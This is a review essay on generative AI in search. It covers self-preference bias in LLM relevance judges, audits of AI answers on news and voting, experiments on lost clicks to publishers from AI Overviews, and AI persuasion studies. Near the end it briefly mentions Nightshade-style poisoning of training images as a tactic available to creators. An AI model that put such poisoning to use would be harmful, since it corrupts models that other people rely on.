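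In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin looked for such shared errors. They used TREC's human labels to sort search results into an ideal order and compared this with rankings by language models. On the 2019 data, when humans judged the results, the ideal ranking had an nDCG@10 of 0.89 and the best language model ranking, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had 0.75. When the related Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and Flash's ranking scored 0.95.

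Balog and colleagues interpret the reversal as a bias towards rankers that use language models. But the comparison also favours human judges, because the ideal ranking was built from the same human labels used to score it. The experiment shows a large disagreement but probably overstates how much of that disagreement is due to the judge. Balog and colleagues found no comparable bias towards text rewritten by AI.

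*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) has cleaner evidence of self-preference. It reports on judges made from re-rankers, models that re-sort an initial list of results. The judge made from the smaller RankLLaMA model put that model's results first and the larger version's second, and the judge made from the larger version did the reverse. A difference in quality can't explain the reversal, since only the judge changed. The preference does not always determine which ranker comes first, however. In *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, a ranker built on the same model as the judge did not come first.

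More data or more judges may not remove these biases. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that adding test questions does not average out a judge's bias, and recommends rotating several judges across the questions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different judges tend to disagree with people on the same items, and that a majority vote of five did no better than the best single judge. Both studies compared language models in general, not search engines.

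Entrants in TREC's 2025 RAG track could submit automatic judgments for long, multi-sentence requests. The best agreed with people at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, which overrated between 19% and 45% of passages on a yes-or-no scale. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so developers can't use confidence to decide which labels a person should check. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026, and even these models were right 85% to 93% of the time when their choice between two passages stayed the same after the order was swapped.

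On this evidence, LLM judges can separate strong search systems from weak ones, and a company that keeps checking them against its users can rely on them for everyday development. Human judgments are still needed to show that a new system built on a language model beats a close rival.

A decisive test would measure how much the LLM judge inflates each system's score, as well as how often its labels match people's. People with real information needs would supply new topics and label the results, and a second group would label the same results independently. The competing systems would have to be close in quality, and only some of them should use the judge's model. Researchers could then compare how often the judge and the second group reverse the first group's ranking of two systems, and check whether the judge's reversals favour systems related to it. If the judge reversed rankings no more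 often than the second group and showed no bias, the slow-search reply would hold. If it was biased only towards related systems, organisers could still use a judge from an unrelated family of models. The TREC study and the experiment by Balog and colleagues both lacked a second set of human labels. The Bing study compared labellers but did not test whether GPT-4 favoured search systems built on similar models.

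## What generated answers do to readers, publishers and society

A generated answer can be accurate and still do harm, for instance by keeping readers from visiting the website whose research it uses. In chapter 7, Mitra and colleagues consider what happens to society when people routinely use generative AI to find information. They use a framework that Gausen and others designed for developers. In this framework, a *consequence* is a large change that results from deploying a technology. A *mechanism* is a feature of the technology, or of how companies develop it, that helps cause the change. A *risk* is the resulting danger to particular people or institutions. The mechanisms are the most useful part in practice because developers can act on them directly.

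| Consequence | Mechanisms | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of the information ecosystem | Content pollution, the "game of telephone", search engine manipulation, worse retrieval, unmoderated access to models, the paradox of reuse | Society |
| Concentration of power | Control of computing power and data, AI persuasion, AI alignment | Society |
| Marginalization | Unpaid or badly paid data work, amplified bias, exposure of private information | Society |
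| Decline of innovation | Industry influence on academic research, careless use of AI in papers and peer review | Information retrieval research |
| Ecological impact | Energy, water and electronic waste, persuasive advertising by polluting industries | The environment |

Generative AI marginalizes the people whose work goes into the models as well as those whom the models stereotype. Developers trained models on the work of writers and artists without paying them, and paid data labellers very little. If people can't earn a living by writing for the web, the web gets worse, and so does search. Innovation may also suffer because academics rely on large companies for computing power and data, and so tend to study what suits those companies.

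The environmental figures are for data centres in general, so they don't measure how much generated answers add to electricity use. Data centres used more than 4% of US electricity in 2022, and one forecast put their share at 6% by 2026.

Mitra and colleagues call their account "both incomplete and speculative". Researchers have since tested parts of it, mostly those about accuracy, clicks and persuasion.

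### Errors between the source and the reader

When a search assistant retrieves pages and a model summarises them, information can change along the way, like a message whispered from player to player in the game of telephone. Readers see the summary first, so they rely on the model to assess whether each page is relevant and trustworthy. The model may get a detail wrong, or copy a sentence correctly but leave out the context that qualified it. Links would let readers catch such errors, but Mitra and colleagues doubted that many people would open them.

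Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. It found that people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

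Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes this work and adds that few of the unsupported claims were made up and most lacked a citation.

*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), from the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports the broadest audit of answers about news. The BBC led the work, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, it is a poor guide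 to how often readers get false facts. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of bad sourcing.

It is unclear whether assistants were improving at the time. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the comparable part of the EBU audit, according to ASIS, a security industry association. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, as reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Both results can be right, because an assistant can get better at citing the BBC while still repeating propaganda.

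Questions about voting have clearer answers, and a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. In October 2026, the Dewey Square Group tested seven AI services for a nonprofit, using real voters' questions. NPR published the results the day before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said the web version gave comparable results.

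ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the Dewey Square figure. Its headline figure of 29% is much higher because it also counts answers that were incomplete or unclear.

We can't tell from most of these audits whether people would have done better with an ordinary list of links, although Mitra and colleagues recommend judging the risks of a new system against those of existing search. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

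NPR judged search engines leniently, counting a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. A real reader might open the one bad link among several good ones. That leniency makes the chatbots' lead more convincing, though 30 questions is a small test. Google objected that such questions are rare and said that many of the failed answers had useful context and links.

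Mitra and colleagues also predicted that people who get used to neat summaries would lose the skill of judging sources. This is still a forecast, and the nearest evidence concerns a benefit. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either an AI voter guide or their preferred source of election information. Those with the guide chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences, which supports the editors' hope that AI can help people with complicated tasks. But the guide drew on nonpartisan data from one organisation, and an experiment during a single election can't measure how years of ready-made answers affect a person's judgement.

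### The paradox of reuse

Websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit make search engines useful, and search engines have traditionally sent them visitors in return. Those visitors see advertisements, buy subscriptions or become contributors. If the search engine uses a site's content to answer the question itself, fewer people visit, and the site has less money and fewer contributors. It then produces less, and eventually the search engine has fewer good pages to answer from. Taraborelli named this the paradox of reuse. Mitra and colleagues expected language models to make it much worse, because some of them repeat information from a site without naming it, and others don't display their links prominently.

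There is now good evidence for the first step, the loss of visits. Pew's data covered 68,879 Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to those without one. This doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for questions and long queries, and people may click less on those anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzes the same data and is also observational, so it can't establish cause either.

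Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to measure how AI Overviews affect clicks. They had 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was removed, a fall of 38% (39.8% in the revised figures). The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, as we would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

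Overviews appeared on 42 of every 100 searches, and each reduced clicks to websites by an average of 0.23, so websites lost roughly ten visits per 100 searches. The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and the loss may differ on phones.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the kinds that show them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). More searches could make up for fewer clicks on each. In its defence, Google has also said the clicks websites still get are of higher quality.

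Agarwal and Sen found no support for either claim. The number of searches did not change, and visitors who clicked through stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave immediately. People who saw overviews didn't rate their searches as better or easier. But two weeks may be too short for search habits to change, and a questionnaire could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

The best evidence for the editors' hopes about access and time comes from an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers in late 2024, analysed in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Everyone searched the newspaper's archive, but some readers also got an AI answer, with links, above the results. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles in all. They also consumed 82% more information while spending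 only 13% more time on the site. Their reading covered more topics and overlapped more with that of other readers, which counts against the fear that AI answers isolate people in separate filter bubbles.

Lee and colleagues counted an AI answer as consumed if it appeared on the page, so the 82% measures what the newspaper delivered rather than what anyone read or remembered.

The increase in articles opened is consistent with the losses on Google. Every search in the Washington Post experiment led back to the newspaper, so the newspaper gained from extra searches. Lee and colleagues point out that a search company that answers from many publishers' work can keep the extra searches for itself. Generated answers may therefore help a publisher that runs them but hurt one that only supplies the material.

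The later steps of the paradox are less certain. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But AI Overviews can't explain the whole decline, because Google introduced them two years into that period. None of these studies measured the last step, in which answers get worse because publishers produce less.

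### Content pollution and the loss of click signals

Content pollution could also damage the supply of good material. An article used to take time to write, so readers could partly judge the effort behind it by its length and polish. A model can produce the same polish in seconds, so careful and careless pages now look alike. People can publish generated pages in bulk to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. Search engines pick up some of these pages, and models then write answers from them. Developers may also train new models on the generated text, which can make those models worse, an effect researchers call "model collapse".

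By 2024, Mitra and colleagues had many examples of the early stages of information pollution, including fake travel guides on Amazon and news sites that were almost entirely AI-generated. The effect on generated answers is harder to establish. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. Pollution could therefore reach readers through generated answers. But in NPR's own test, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. The test therefore gave no sign that generated answers are generally more exposed to such sources.

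Generated answers may also make search engines worse, because the engines use clicks to improve their rankings. If many people skip the first link and open the third, the engine can move the third one up, but people who get a generated answer often don't click on any link. The engine's rankings may then get worse, and it will pass weaker pages to the model that writes the answers. Assistants add to the problem by sending their own queries, which may not resemble what people type.

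The loss of clicks is well documented. Agarwal and Sen found that it was largest for the top three results, from which search engines presumably get much of their feedback. A person's next message in a conversation could replace some of the lost information, but in 2024 the methods for inferring satisfaction from conversations were not good enough. Lee and colleagues still regard a missing click as ambiguous. It is not known whether search rankings have become worse as a result.

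### Persuasion, alignment and power

Mitra and colleagues classify AI persuasion under concentration of power because of who would control it. Search and advertising companies already keep detailed records of what people search for. A model could use these records to tailor a message to one person and repeat it in different forms over months. A company that owns the records, the model and the search page could then influence what people buy or how they vote, though the public has no say in how it is run.

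Alignment is a more surprising item on the list, since it is meant to prevent harm. Mitra and colleagues accept that it has reduced some kinds of harmful output. But someone has to decide which answers are acceptable, and they object that developers currently do. They want companies to keep moderating content, with outside oversight of the values involved. The same objection applies to ranking search results, although lower-ranked views still appear on the page.

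There is now strong evidence that models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

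The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

However, these models had instructions to persuade, and people talked with them directly about the issue. Mitra and colleagues were more worried about quiet influence over a long period, which the first experiment couldn't test because its conversations typically lasted only about 14 minutes. These experiments therefore show that models can persuade people in an open argument, but they don't show that models can change opinions slowly and unnoticed.

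### Proposed remedies and the publishers' dispute

Most of the remedies that Mitra and colleagues propose would change the incentives to misuse AI. Legal penalties could deter governments from covert propaganda, and better spam filters could make scams less profitable. They want companies to decide explicitly whether to launch a product and to make clear who is responsible for monitoring it afterwards. They also want products tested with real users and with people who try to make them fail, because a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a product built on it will work. Public computing power and data would let universities develop alternatives to the companies' systems. These suggestions are sensible, but the chapter has little evidence on how well they would work.

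"Information Access in the Era of Generative AI" suggests licensing deals and collective action for writers and publishers. It cites the Hollywood strikes as a case where workers understood their bargaining position and won concessions. Creators could also withhold their data, or use tools such as Nightshade to alter images so that they damage models trained on them.

Regulators have focused on consent. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their content in AI Overviews, and European antitrust regulators have received complaints about the feature. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that their experiment can't settle the legal questions, but its evidence that summaries replace visits could matter in copyright cases, where courts consider harm to the market for the original work.

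Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would bring the visitors back. If one newspaper withdraws its articles, Google can still write an overview from other newspapers' reports, and that overview will still take clicks from the sites listed below it. The newspaper would lose its citation, but this would be a small loss because citations produced only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. A licence fee would replace some of the lost advertising income, but not the chance to turn visitors into subscribers, and small publishers would struggle to negotiate a fee.

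Publishers would have more influence if many of them withdrew together, because the answers might then become noticeably worse. That would give Google a reason to pay them or to make its links more prominent, but readers would get poorer answers in the meantime.
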